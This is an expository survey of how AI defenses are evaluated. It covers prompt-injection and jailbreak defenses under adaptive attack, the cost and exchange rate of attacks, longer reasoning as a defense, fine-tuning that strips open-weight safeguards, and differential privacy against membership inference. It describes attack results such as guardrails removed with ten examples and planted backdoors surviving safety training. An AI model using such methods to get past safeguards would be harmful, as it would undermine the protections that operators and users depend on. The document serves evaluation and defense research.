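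The team chose the attack it expected to work best on each defense and used different benchmarks for different defenses, so the table does not rank them. PIGuard's 71% could reflect a stronger filter or a less suitable attack. Participants in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but these counts depend on how many attempts each defense faced. In one set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded on all of them, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. This is good evidence for using human testers, but it compares a crowd with a single program.

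Some of the attackers also had generous access. The automated search could see the filters' confidence scores, which an operator could hide. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing part of its procedure, but this secrecy gave it only a little protection. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defense and 95% with full knowledge of it.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train AI agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only against static attacks. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but it never got a signal it could use to improve, so they did not count its failure as evidence of robustness. This was sensible, since attacks on image classifiers had also failed for lack of a useful signal and later succeeded.

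### Whether a defense can be broken, and at what price

Nasr and colleagues ask whether a well-resourced attacker can break a defense, and say they are not studying how hard that is. Ehghaghi and colleagues start from the cryptographic work factor and ask how much effort breaking a defense takes. The two arguments share some premises but not all.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defense and not the limits of the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues assume that real attackers have finite budgets and look for a good return, so a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the cost. Both can be right, because a severe test is useful even if few real attackers are that capable.

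Both sides accept that a system can be secure because it is too expensive to break. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems are safe only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. But they don't want to count a defense as secure if a cluster of graphics chips can break it in 24 hours. Suppose renting the cluster for a day costs $2,000 (an invented figure). That would deter a scammer who expects to make $500, but would hardly slow down a group willing to spend $1 million. Whether this defense is good enough depends on what a successful attack is worth, and neither kind of test measures that.

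The work-factor argument also assumes that the measured cost of an attack is close to the true cost, which is its weakest premise. The cost of the best attack tested is an upper bound, since someone may later find a less expensive one. In cryptography, specialists spend years looking for shortcuts before anyone relies on a cipher's work factor. Two of the three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran adjust to the model under attack, but none was tailored to a specific defense, so the measured costs could still fall substantially. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that it is hard to tell whether a defense has removed weaknesses or only made them harder to find.

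The two groups also explain the misleading near-zero rates differently. Ehghaghi and colleagues blame incomplete accounting of attackers' costs. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed list of old jailbreaks won't beat a new filter however much compute the attacker has. But the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* were both adaptive and well funded, and its headline results don't show how much of the jump from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign came from adapting the attack and how much from spending more on it.

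A jailbreak's high price deters people only if each of them has to pay it. If one attacker spends $2,000 on a jailbreak and a thousand people then use it, the cost averages $2 per person.

Whether a defense can be broken is the right question when one success could be catastrophic, attackers can share what they find, or a paper claims to have solved a problem. The cost of breaking it is more useful to know when each success does limited harm, attackers are after profit, and the operator can ban accounts and fix weaknesses. An operator also needs to know this cost when every available defense can be broken and one must still be deployed. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes worst-case tests from realistic estimates of robustness. But a cost estimate means little until capable people have tried hard to find a cheaper attack.

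### The exchange rate

The price of an attack also depends on how much the defender spends. Let A(D) be the compute that an attacker needs to reach some fixed success rate when the defender has spent D. The exchange rate is how many times more the attacker must spend when the defender doubles spending:

exchange rate = A(2D) / A(D)

At an exchange rate of 2, the attacker has to double its spending each time the defender does. Below 2, the attacker can keep up with a smaller proportional increase. If A(D) is a straight line with slope s on a log-log plot, the exchange rate is 2^s. A slope of 0.5 gives an exchange rate of about 1.41, so a defender who spends 1,000 times as much forces the attacker to spend only about 32 times as much.

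*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured this for language models that classify text, for instance as spam or not spam. The models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers generated new attacks on the current model and then trained the model on them. They also estimated how much compute a gradient attack needed to reach a 2% success rate.

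Howe and colleagues found an exchange rate below 2 for every model size they studied. The rate was worse for the defender when the attack at test time differed from the one used in training. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so they suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage.

An exchange rate describes changes in spending and leaves out the total amounts spent. In one experiment, adversarial training used 0.001% as much compute as the model's original training. Attacks that used a tenth of that amount per message succeeded 50% of the time before the adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. Ten such attacks used as much compute as the entire defense. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker uses more compute for every message, so a defender can accept a poor exchange rate if attacks are numerous and hard to reuse.

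Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the same data to see how the cost of defense grows with the size of the model. The attack stayed fixed at 128 steps, and the target was an attack success rate of 10% or less. For the spam task, the compute needed for defense grew as

D ∝ N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute to defend. Meanwhile the 128-step attack takes about ten times as much, because every step runs the larger model. As a share of the original training compute, the defense fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

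This is weak evidence that size helps the defender. The smaller models went through more rounds of training, which may have inflated their measured compute and made the exponent look lower than it is. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimate is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The kind of training also mattered. After adversarial training on a weaker attack, no model reached the 10% target with any amount of defense compute in the data.

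### Longer reasoning as a defense

A defender can also use more compute each time the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without training them against the attacks. They plotted attack success against both how much the model reasoned and the attacker's resources, which few papers do.

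On tasks with a clear rule, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controls, attack success often fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. But on requests for harmful help, an automated attacker needed only a few attempts to succeed at every level of reasoning, because it could usually find a phrasing that the model's rules arguably allowed, and more reasoning can't make an ambiguous rule clear. OpenAI's researchers attribute this result to a mismatch between those rules and the standard used for grading.

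Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels. They did not know which level they faced, and the order was random, so the results can't come from testers trying harder against one level. When an attack succeeded, testers reused it on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
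| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Each average number of attempts comes from only 20 successful attacks. If every attempt at a given level has the same chance of success, the gap between 11.0 and 22.6 is about two standard errors, and the three levels in between are indistinguishable. The levels are also labels, not amounts of compute, so the table doesn't give an exchange rate.

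Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in open models. Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning again made little difference to how models handled harmful requests. The injections came from a fixed dataset, so an adaptive attacker might well undo some of the gain.

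Their main objection concerns access. OpenAI's results assume that attackers see only the final answer, but some developers show the reasoning too. If every token of visible reasoning has at least a chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, then

chance of a leak in L tokens ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

This is the formula for repeated attempts, except that the defender supplies the attempts. When Wu and colleagues counted unsafe text in the reasoning as a failure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range of limits. They acknowledge that unsafe reasoning is not always dangerous, because an agent may consider a malicious instruction without acting on it. But it is a serious problem if the reasoning contains a password. The same increase in the defender's compute can therefore raise or lower a model's robustness on the frontier, depending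 on what the attacker can see.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that extra compute mainly helps models that are already fairly robust. They tested models that read images as well as text. An attacker altered a picture to make the model misidentify an object, while the prompt described the object correctly and told the model to trust the description if the two conflicted. The researchers increased inference compute by repeating the description. The table shows the average number of steps that a gradient attack needed:

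| Earlier adversarial training | No description | Given once | Given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Some | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

For the most robust model, a single description doubled the attacker's work, and repeating it five times added only another quarter. The other two models gained little in absolute terms. McDonald and colleagues think a model has to understand an altered picture well enough to follow instructions about it before extra compute can help much.

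The earlier training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In a separate test without step-by-step reasoning, the extensively trained model classified 62.0% of them correctly, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary model. On attacked pictures, the extensively trained model classified 62.0% correctly and the ordinary model 38.0%. An operator who cared only about unaltered pictures would prefer the ordinary model, and extra reasoning would not change that.

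Newer models still benefit from longer reasoning, but perhaps only slightly. In *Climbing the Hill*, raising GPT-5.6-Terra from low to high reasoning reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 19.4% to 17.6% with one attempt, and from 48.4% to 43.6% with ten. Giving the attacker ten attempts instead of one had a much larger effect, more than doubling the success rate at every reasoning setting. The researchers did not retrain their attacker for each setting, so the figures don't show how well each setting would hold up against an attacker adapted to it.

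An operator pays for longer reasoning on harmless requests too. If one request in a thousand is an attack and all requests get the same increase, about 99.9% of the extra spending goes to honest users. Those users may get better answers, so it would be unfair to count all of the spending as safety overhead.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. Its developer can't ban them or take back their copies. For these models, researchers often measure the attacker's budget in fine-tuning steps, where each step is one update to the model's parameters. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives such training, and its measured durability is

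durability = the fewest steps that remove the safeguard, over all training settings tried

The attacker's settings include the training examples, the size of each update, the parameters that may change, and the random seed. Trying another setting can lower the measured durability but never raise it. Suppose a safeguard survives 1,000 steps in nine settings but fails after 40 steps in a tenth. Its durability is 40 steps, because an attacker can choose the tenth setting. Testing only the first nine would have given a result of "more than 1,000", overstating the durability by a factor of at least 25.

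Some safeguards have failed against attackers with very small budgets. Canale cites earlier work in which ten harmful examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model. Canale also cites a study that compromised a model's safety by removing about 3% of its parameters, with little loss of usefulness. A budget that counts only fine-tuning steps would not capture that attack.

Canale's own experiments show how much durability can depend on the training used to test it. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, in models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and then tried to train it away. Training that included the trigger removed the behavior within 128 to 256 examples. Ordinary safety training, without the trigger, failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes. The defender did the fine-tuning here, but whoever does it, a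 behavior may survive only because they did not know what to train on.

Even an accurate number of steps can sound more impressive than it is. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 steps with 32 examples of 500 tokens each come to

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1,000 × 32 × 500) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

A chip that sustained 300 trillion operations per second would finish in about 37 minutes. The attacker would probably need several such runs to find a setting that worked and left the model useful. But only one person has to do this, because they can publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

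## Privacy research: trade-off curves backed by a guarantee

Someone may later find a better attack on a safeguard than any its testers tried. Researchers who protect the privacy of training data have the same problem, but they can use differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy, to prove an upper limit on how well any attack can work. They can therefore plot a model's accuracy against this proven limit as well as against the success of the attacks they tried. But researchers and companies often choose points on the curve where the limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

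### What differential privacy guarantees

A model can reveal information about the people whose data it was trained on. Even the presence of someone's record in the training data can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was used learns that the person has the disease. Attempts to determine whether a record was in the training data are called membership inference attacks.

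Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a result. Let A be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as a training run, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

Pr[A(D) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in O] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit. δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people, because a procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition.

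The guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, now or in the future. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, illustrate this with a world of humans and ghosts. The two behave identically, but ghosts have no records in any database. An adversary has 50 years to work out whether a particular person is a ghost. It may know everything else about that person, run clinical trials and fill databases with people of its choice, but if the total ε is small, it still can't tell whether the person is a ghost.

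The privacy guarantee holds against attackers with any budget, including those who adapt to the defense. This is the main difference from jailbreak robustness, where few defenses have a comparable guarantee, partly because nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer.

The guarantee covers only what an analysis reveals about someone because their own data was included. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium. This is not a breach of differential privacy, because it could happen whether or not that smoker took part.

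### From epsilon to an attacker's success rate

To apply the definition to membership inference, let O be the results that lead the attacker to guess "this person was in the data". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate (TPR), the chance of flagging somebody who was in the data. The one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance of flagging somebody who wasn't. So

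TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

These are the limits for an attacker who wrongly flags one outsider in a thousand, with δ small enough to ignore:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Random guessing would give a true-positive rate of 0.1%, so at ε = 1 the best possible attack is less than three times as good as guessing. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which is no limit. At this false-positive rate, the formula stops being useful at about ε = 6.9, where e^ε reaches 1,000. The 99.97% comes from applying the definition to the opposite guess, that the person was not in the data. An ε of 8 still limits a very cautious attacker, whose true-positive rate can't exceed 0.3% at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

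The guarantee holds against every attacker at every ε, but at ε = 8 it allows an attack that is nearly always right. Real attacks may fall well short of that limit. The blog *Ted is writing things* explains that differential privacy gives an upper bound on the risk and an attack gives a lower bound. The true risk lies between the two, and when ε is large, that range can cover almost every possible level of risk.

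### How noisy training produces a curve

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates a gradient for each (the direction in which to change the parameters to do better on that example) and moves the model along the average. DP-SGD adds two steps. It first clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that exceed a fixed length. It then adds random noise to the average:

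update = (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B)) / B + noise

Here B is the number of examples in the batch. Clipping limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise masks the remaining effect. A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε from the amount of noise, the batch size, the dataset size and the number of steps. More noise gives a smaller ε and usually a less accurate model, so training at several noise levels gives a curve of accuracy against ε.

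*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. An ordinary model classified 94.5% of test pictures correctly. Two DP-SGD models came fairly close, at 91.1% and 88.3%, but their ε values were above 100 million and above 3,000, too high for a meaningful guarantee. Aerni and colleagues say nobody can yet combine high accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 or less without using extra public data.

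*ScoreShield* (2026) covers a more familiar range of ε. It protects the similarity scores that a language model can use to look up documents. With Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 55% without privacy, 39% at ε = 1, about 40% at ε = 10, and between 52% and 55% at ε = 100. A baseline, presumably the same model without the documents, scored 46%. On these figures, looking up documents with privacy protection improved accuracy only at ε = 100, which is too large to guarantee much. The best private result also used δ = 0.01 with a database of 22,880 entries. If each entry is one unit of privacy, a procedure that published about 229 of them outright would meet that standard.

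The best-known language model with a strong guarantee is Google's VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report that they trained it from the start with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They compare it with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
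|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Sinha and colleagues estimate that privacy sets language models back by roughly five years of progress. They measured how much of what the models wrote was factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the architecture and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

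The researchers also tested whether VaultGemma had memorized its training text. They took about a million samples, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every ordinary Gemma model did this at a detectable rate, while VaultGemma never did.

These results are better than the field once expected. According to *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020), strong privacy settings produced useless models on complex tasks, and settings that preserved accuracy gave little effective privacy. VaultGemma has a strong formal guarantee and is still useful, though far behind an ordinary model.

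### Compute as a third axis

A developer can recover some of the lost accuracy by spending more on training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how much. Their laws, with some changes, guided the training of VaultGemma. They count compute at the usual six operations per parameter for each token. What matters most for accuracy is the noise-batch ratio, the amount of noise in the averaged gradient. Doubling the batch spreads the same noise over twice as many examples, so it halves the ratio, at twice the compute. But it also means that the model sees each person's data more often, so the accountant requires more noise. The benefit starts to fade when the batch size reaches about

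N × √(ε/T)

where N is the number of people in the dataset and T is the number of training steps.

McKenna and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 noise levels and without noise. They then interpolated between the results to predict how well a model would perform for almost any combination of compute, privacy and data.

With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, extra compute stopped helping at about 10²⁰ operations, when the best model had 114 million parameters. A developer with more compute than that would need more people's data or a larger ε to benefit from it. Training without privacy has no such ceiling at these scales. Private models should also be much smaller. For 10²² operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without.

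Papers commonly draw the trade-off curve by fixing the model size, batch size and number of steps and varying only ε. McKenna and colleagues found that the best configuration changes with ε, so a curve drawn this way understates what private training can do. A model trained with a well-chosen configuration matched the best of three fixed configurations using a fifth of the compute.

VaultGemma shows how much compute private training can use. Its training took 100,000 steps, each on about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 53 trillion tokens. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for ordinary training is 20. The training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, enough to train an ordinary model with around 50 billion parameters under that rule.

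The comparison with Gemma 3 1B therefore matches the models on size, which largely determines running cost, but not on training cost. An operator choosing between two finished models can reasonably ignore the difference, but a developer deciding how to spend a training budget would find privacy much more expensive than it appears from the table of test scores.

### How favorable points get chosen

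An ε gives readers something to check, but someone has to choose its value. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) observed that developers often choose a large ε to get an acceptable model, with little understanding of how this affects privacy.

Dwork and colleagues found much the same in 2016 when they interviewed 11 people at seven organizations, all the ones they knew to be using differential privacy. One organization had a total privacy budget (ε) of 0.1, while another was considering 1, 2 or 4 per year. Some had run simulations until the results were accurate enough for their product, and others had calculated the ε that would match an earlier system's accuracy. One person said of their organization's setting, "It is an arbitrary choice." Only the approach that started from a model of possible attacks put privacy first, and its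 results were more accurate than the organization needed.

Almost everyone else had favored usefulness. Dwork and colleagues warn that a large ε can amount to "privacy theatre", in which an organization uses the technique so weakly that it protects nobody.

The period a privacy budget covers also matters, because losses add up. A budget of 2 per year comes to 10 after five years if the same people's data stays in use.

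The unit of privacy, meaning what the definition counts as "one person's data", is an even less visible choice. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a film recommendation service. A guarantee for each film hides whether a customer watched that film, but it doesn't hide a long-standing taste for pornography. Hiding that requires a guarantee for the customer's whole history. If somebody contributes k units, their guarantee can weaken from ε to as much as k × ε.

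VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units and that a document could appear up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. For a text that appears seven times, the guarantee may be as weak as ε = 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million. A person who wrote hundreds of web pages would have even less protection. These limits are consistent with the ε = 2 claim, which covers passages of text rather than people. McKenna and colleagues caution that training on user data may require a guarantee for each user.

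A reported ε can also omit the privacy loss from tuning. Suppose a researcher trains 20 models on the same private data, each with ε = 1, and publishes the most accurate. The choice of model also depends on the data, so reporting only the winning run's ε understates the total privacy loss. Adding up the runs gives a total ε of 20, though more careful accounting can often give a lower figure.

Official guidance now covers many of these problems. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) arranges what to check in a pyramid. According to The Auditor, ε is at the top, factors such as security are in the middle, and the way the organization collects data is at the bottom. Each level depends on those below it, so a small ε gives little protection if anyone can steal the original records.

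Dwork and colleagues proposed a public Epsilon Registry, where firms would disclose their ε and other important choices so that outsiders could compare them. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the guarantees of real deployments vary greatly and are still often not fully disclosed. They want a standard privacy label.

### Why average accuracy hides privacy leaks

Many researchers think differential privacy reduces accuracy too much. They propose defenses that have no proof of privacy and test them with membership inference attacks, so, like the makers of jailbreak filters, they have only attack results as evidence that their defenses work.

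For years, researchers mostly reported an attack's average accuracy, the share of its guesses that were right. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that this can't show whether an attacker can confidently identify anybody. Suppose one attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Its average accuracy is 50.25%, which looks harmless. Another attack is right 60% of the time about everyone but never sure about anyone. Average accuracy makes this second attack look much more dangerous, even though it gives only hints about who is a member, while the first exposes some members with certainty.

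Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure. Their own attack, LiRA, was ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates. It trains many copies of the model, some with the target record and some without, and records how confident each copy is about that record. It then calculates

likelihood ratio = Pr(observed confidence, if trained on the record) / Pr(observed confidence, if not)

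and guesses "member" when the ratio is high.

### Five defenses without a guarantee

Aerni and colleagues argue that even this measure can mislead, because researchers usually average it over a whole dataset. They demonstrate this with a deliberately terrible defense that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. For a dataset of n records, the averaged measure satisfies

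TPR ≤ FPR + 1/n

With 50,000 records, the defense looks only 0.002 percentage points worse than perfect privacy. More records would make it look even better without making the person it exposes any safer.

Ordinary models have a milder form of this problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to calculate the risk to each picture separately. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack correctly identified a training picture 4% of the time on average, but 99.9% of the time for the most vulnerable picture. The pictures most at risk were mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labeled "truck" or a boat on land.

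Nobody can afford to train 20,000 models for every defense. Instead, they planted 500 canaries, records designed to be as vulnerable as the worst cases in real data, and trained 64 models per defense with each canary in half of them. They then adapted the canaries and, where necessary, the attack to five kinds of defense:

- **HAMP** scrambles the confidence scores that the model gives out. The adapted attack ignores the scores and looks only at whether the model labels 18 versions of a picture correctly.
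- **RelaxLoss** stops the model from fitting its training data too closely.
- **SELENA** trains a model on the predictions of other models that never saw the picture in question. But those models may have seen a near-duplicate, so the canaries were mislabeled pictures with a near-duplicate in the data.
- **DFKD** trains the final model only on synthetic pictures.
- **SSL** learns mostly from unlabeled pictures, by one of two methods, SimCLR or MoCo. Changing labels has little effect on it, so the canaries were pictures from a different collection.

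For comparison, they tuned DP-SGD to reach similar accuracy and gave up on any meaningful ε. Leakage in this table is the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate:

| Defense | Accuracy | Leakage, standard test | Leakage, adapted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
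| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |

The adapted test is better, and it changes which defenses are on the frontier. On the standard test, DFKD dominates six of the other nine entries, including two versions of DP-SGD. On the adapted test, its leakage is 55 times as high, and SELENA dominates it. The lack of resemblance between DFKD's synthetic pictures and the private ones was a poor guide to what the model had memorized, though it may be why DFKD's developers and users trusted it.

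Aerni and colleagues conclude that none of the five defenses can compete with well-tuned DP-SGD. At about 88% accuracy this is clearly right, since HAMP leaks ten times as much as DP-SGD for slightly lower accuracy. SELENA is a harder case. It is more accurate than any version of DP-SGD in the table, so nothing there dominates it. But its 52.7% is flattering, because the attack works only when the near-duplicate is also in the training data, and the test included it only half the time. With the duplicate always present, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. (Aerni and colleagues consider that setting not entirely realistic.)

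DP-SGD also has a limit, since increasing accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% raised leakage from 9.5% to 63.2%. A model may have to memorize some unusual pictures to classify similar ones correctly. If so, no defense could do much better at that accuracy.

With ε in the thousands or higher, these versions of DP-SGD are also defenses without a useful guarantee. The 2.7% is only what the best known attack achieved, and the proven upper limit is close to 100%. The study used a single dataset, but its lesson still applies to safety testing. An average attack success rate over hundreds of requests can hide a few dangerous requests that always get through, just as the average over 50,000 pictures hid one that the attack could almost always identify.

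### The 2020 census as a public choice

The US Census Bureau had to choose a point on a privacy-accuracy curve for the whole country. Federal law requires it to keep people's answers confidential, but Congress, states and researchers want detailed figures for small areas. In a test on its 2010 results, the Bureau used only published tables to reconstruct a record for each of the 308,745,538 people counted. Dwork and colleagues report that matching these records to a commercial database correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

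For 2020 the Bureau therefore added differentially private noise to its figures, though it left the total population of each state exact. The economists John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and Ian Schmutte had described this kind of decision as a problem of dividing a scarce resource. The privacy curve shows the best accuracy available at each level of privacy loss, and society should choose the point where a little more accuracy is worth exactly what it costs in privacy. In simplified form, the Bureau should choose ε to maximize

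V(ε) − L(ε)

where V is the value to the public of figures as accurate as ε allows, and L is the harm from the lost privacy. The best point is where the two rise at the same rate. Everybody gets the same ε, so people who care more about privacy can't buy extra, and the decision has to be collective.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows V or L with any precision. In *Differential Privacy*, Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues also proposed an economic method for choosing ε, because they found no rigorous method in use. The framework is still helpful because it shows that mathematics can supply the trade-off curve but can't determine which point on it to choose.

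The Bureau published trial data and asked for comments, then raised ε from 12.2 in one trial to 19.61 for the final redistricting figures. Under the membership inference formula, an ε of 19.61 gives no useful limit on an attacker's success. Defenders replied that the total was spread over many tables and levels of geography, so any single figure used only a small part of it.

Some privacy researchers thought that so large an ε made the guarantee nearly meaningless. The demographer Steven Ruggles and others thought the Bureau had exaggerated the danger, because reconstructing a record does not identify the person and many of the matches could be chance. They also feared that noise would spoil research on small places and groups. Political scientists who tested the trial data warned that it could distort the drawing of voting districts. Many of these disagreements were about the sizes of V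 and L. The dispute over reconstruction was about facts, and better experiments could help settle it.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, ended the use of this curve. Its order banned "noise infusion" in the Bureau's statistical products, effective immediately and without public comment (Georgetown CCF, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026). The Bureau must instead make its figures coarser, for instance by combining small areas, or withhold them (order quoted in NC OSBM, 2026). According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), the Bureau reads the ban as also covering data swapping, an older method that exchanges records between areas.

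Banning a method can only remove options from the frontier between privacy and accuracy. That frontier leaves out trust, and supporters of the ban can fairly argue that people trust figures more when nobody has deliberately altered them. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), written for users of public data, predicts that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves the Bureau back toward its standards for the 1980 census, which the Bureau itself has called insufficient. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that Bureau officials have conceded they will no longer be able to publish some data.

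## Operating points and how they can be cherry-picked

A company that uses differential privacy must choose an ε, and many have chosen one that suits their product. The developer of a jailbreak filter makes a similar choice when setting its threshold, but no theorem limits what an attacker can do at that setting. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models, show how much can depend on this choice. Anthropic has published results for several versions in enough detail for outsiders to check which setting produced each number.

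### How a threshold traces a curve

For a filter, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful messages that it blocks, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages that it blocks. Both rates are 0 at the highest threshold, where the filter blocks nothing, and 1 at the lowest, where it blocks everything. Plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold moves gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection theory that is also common in medical diagnosis. Each point on the curve is an operating point. A perfect filter would reach the top left corner, where it blocks every harmful message and no harmless ones.

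Here are points from the curves of two invented filters:

| Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages caught by G | Harmful messages caught by H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 60% |
| 1% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 95% | 82% |

The curves cross, so neither filter is better at every setting. Someone could make H look better by publishing only the top row, or G by publishing only the bottom one.

Researchers once commonly ranked classifiers by accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, argued against this practice and in favor of ROC curves. Accuracy is especially misleading when one kind of case is rare. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett give the example of two classes in a ratio of 999 to 1, where always guessing the common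 class is right 99.9% of the time. Similarly, if one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter that never blocks anything has 99.9% accuracy. H in the top row stops 60% of the harmful messages but has a lower accuracy, 99.86%.

Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Provost and Fawcett instead calculate an expected cost:

expected cost = p × (1 − TPR) × M + (1 − p) × FPR × B

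Here p is the share of messages that are harmful, M is how bad it is to miss a harmful message, and B is how bad it is to block a harmless one. With one harmful message in a thousand, the best of the invented settings depends on the ratio of M to B. If M is 10 times B, H at 0.1% is best. At 100 times, either filter at 1% is best, and at 1,000 times, G at 5% is best.

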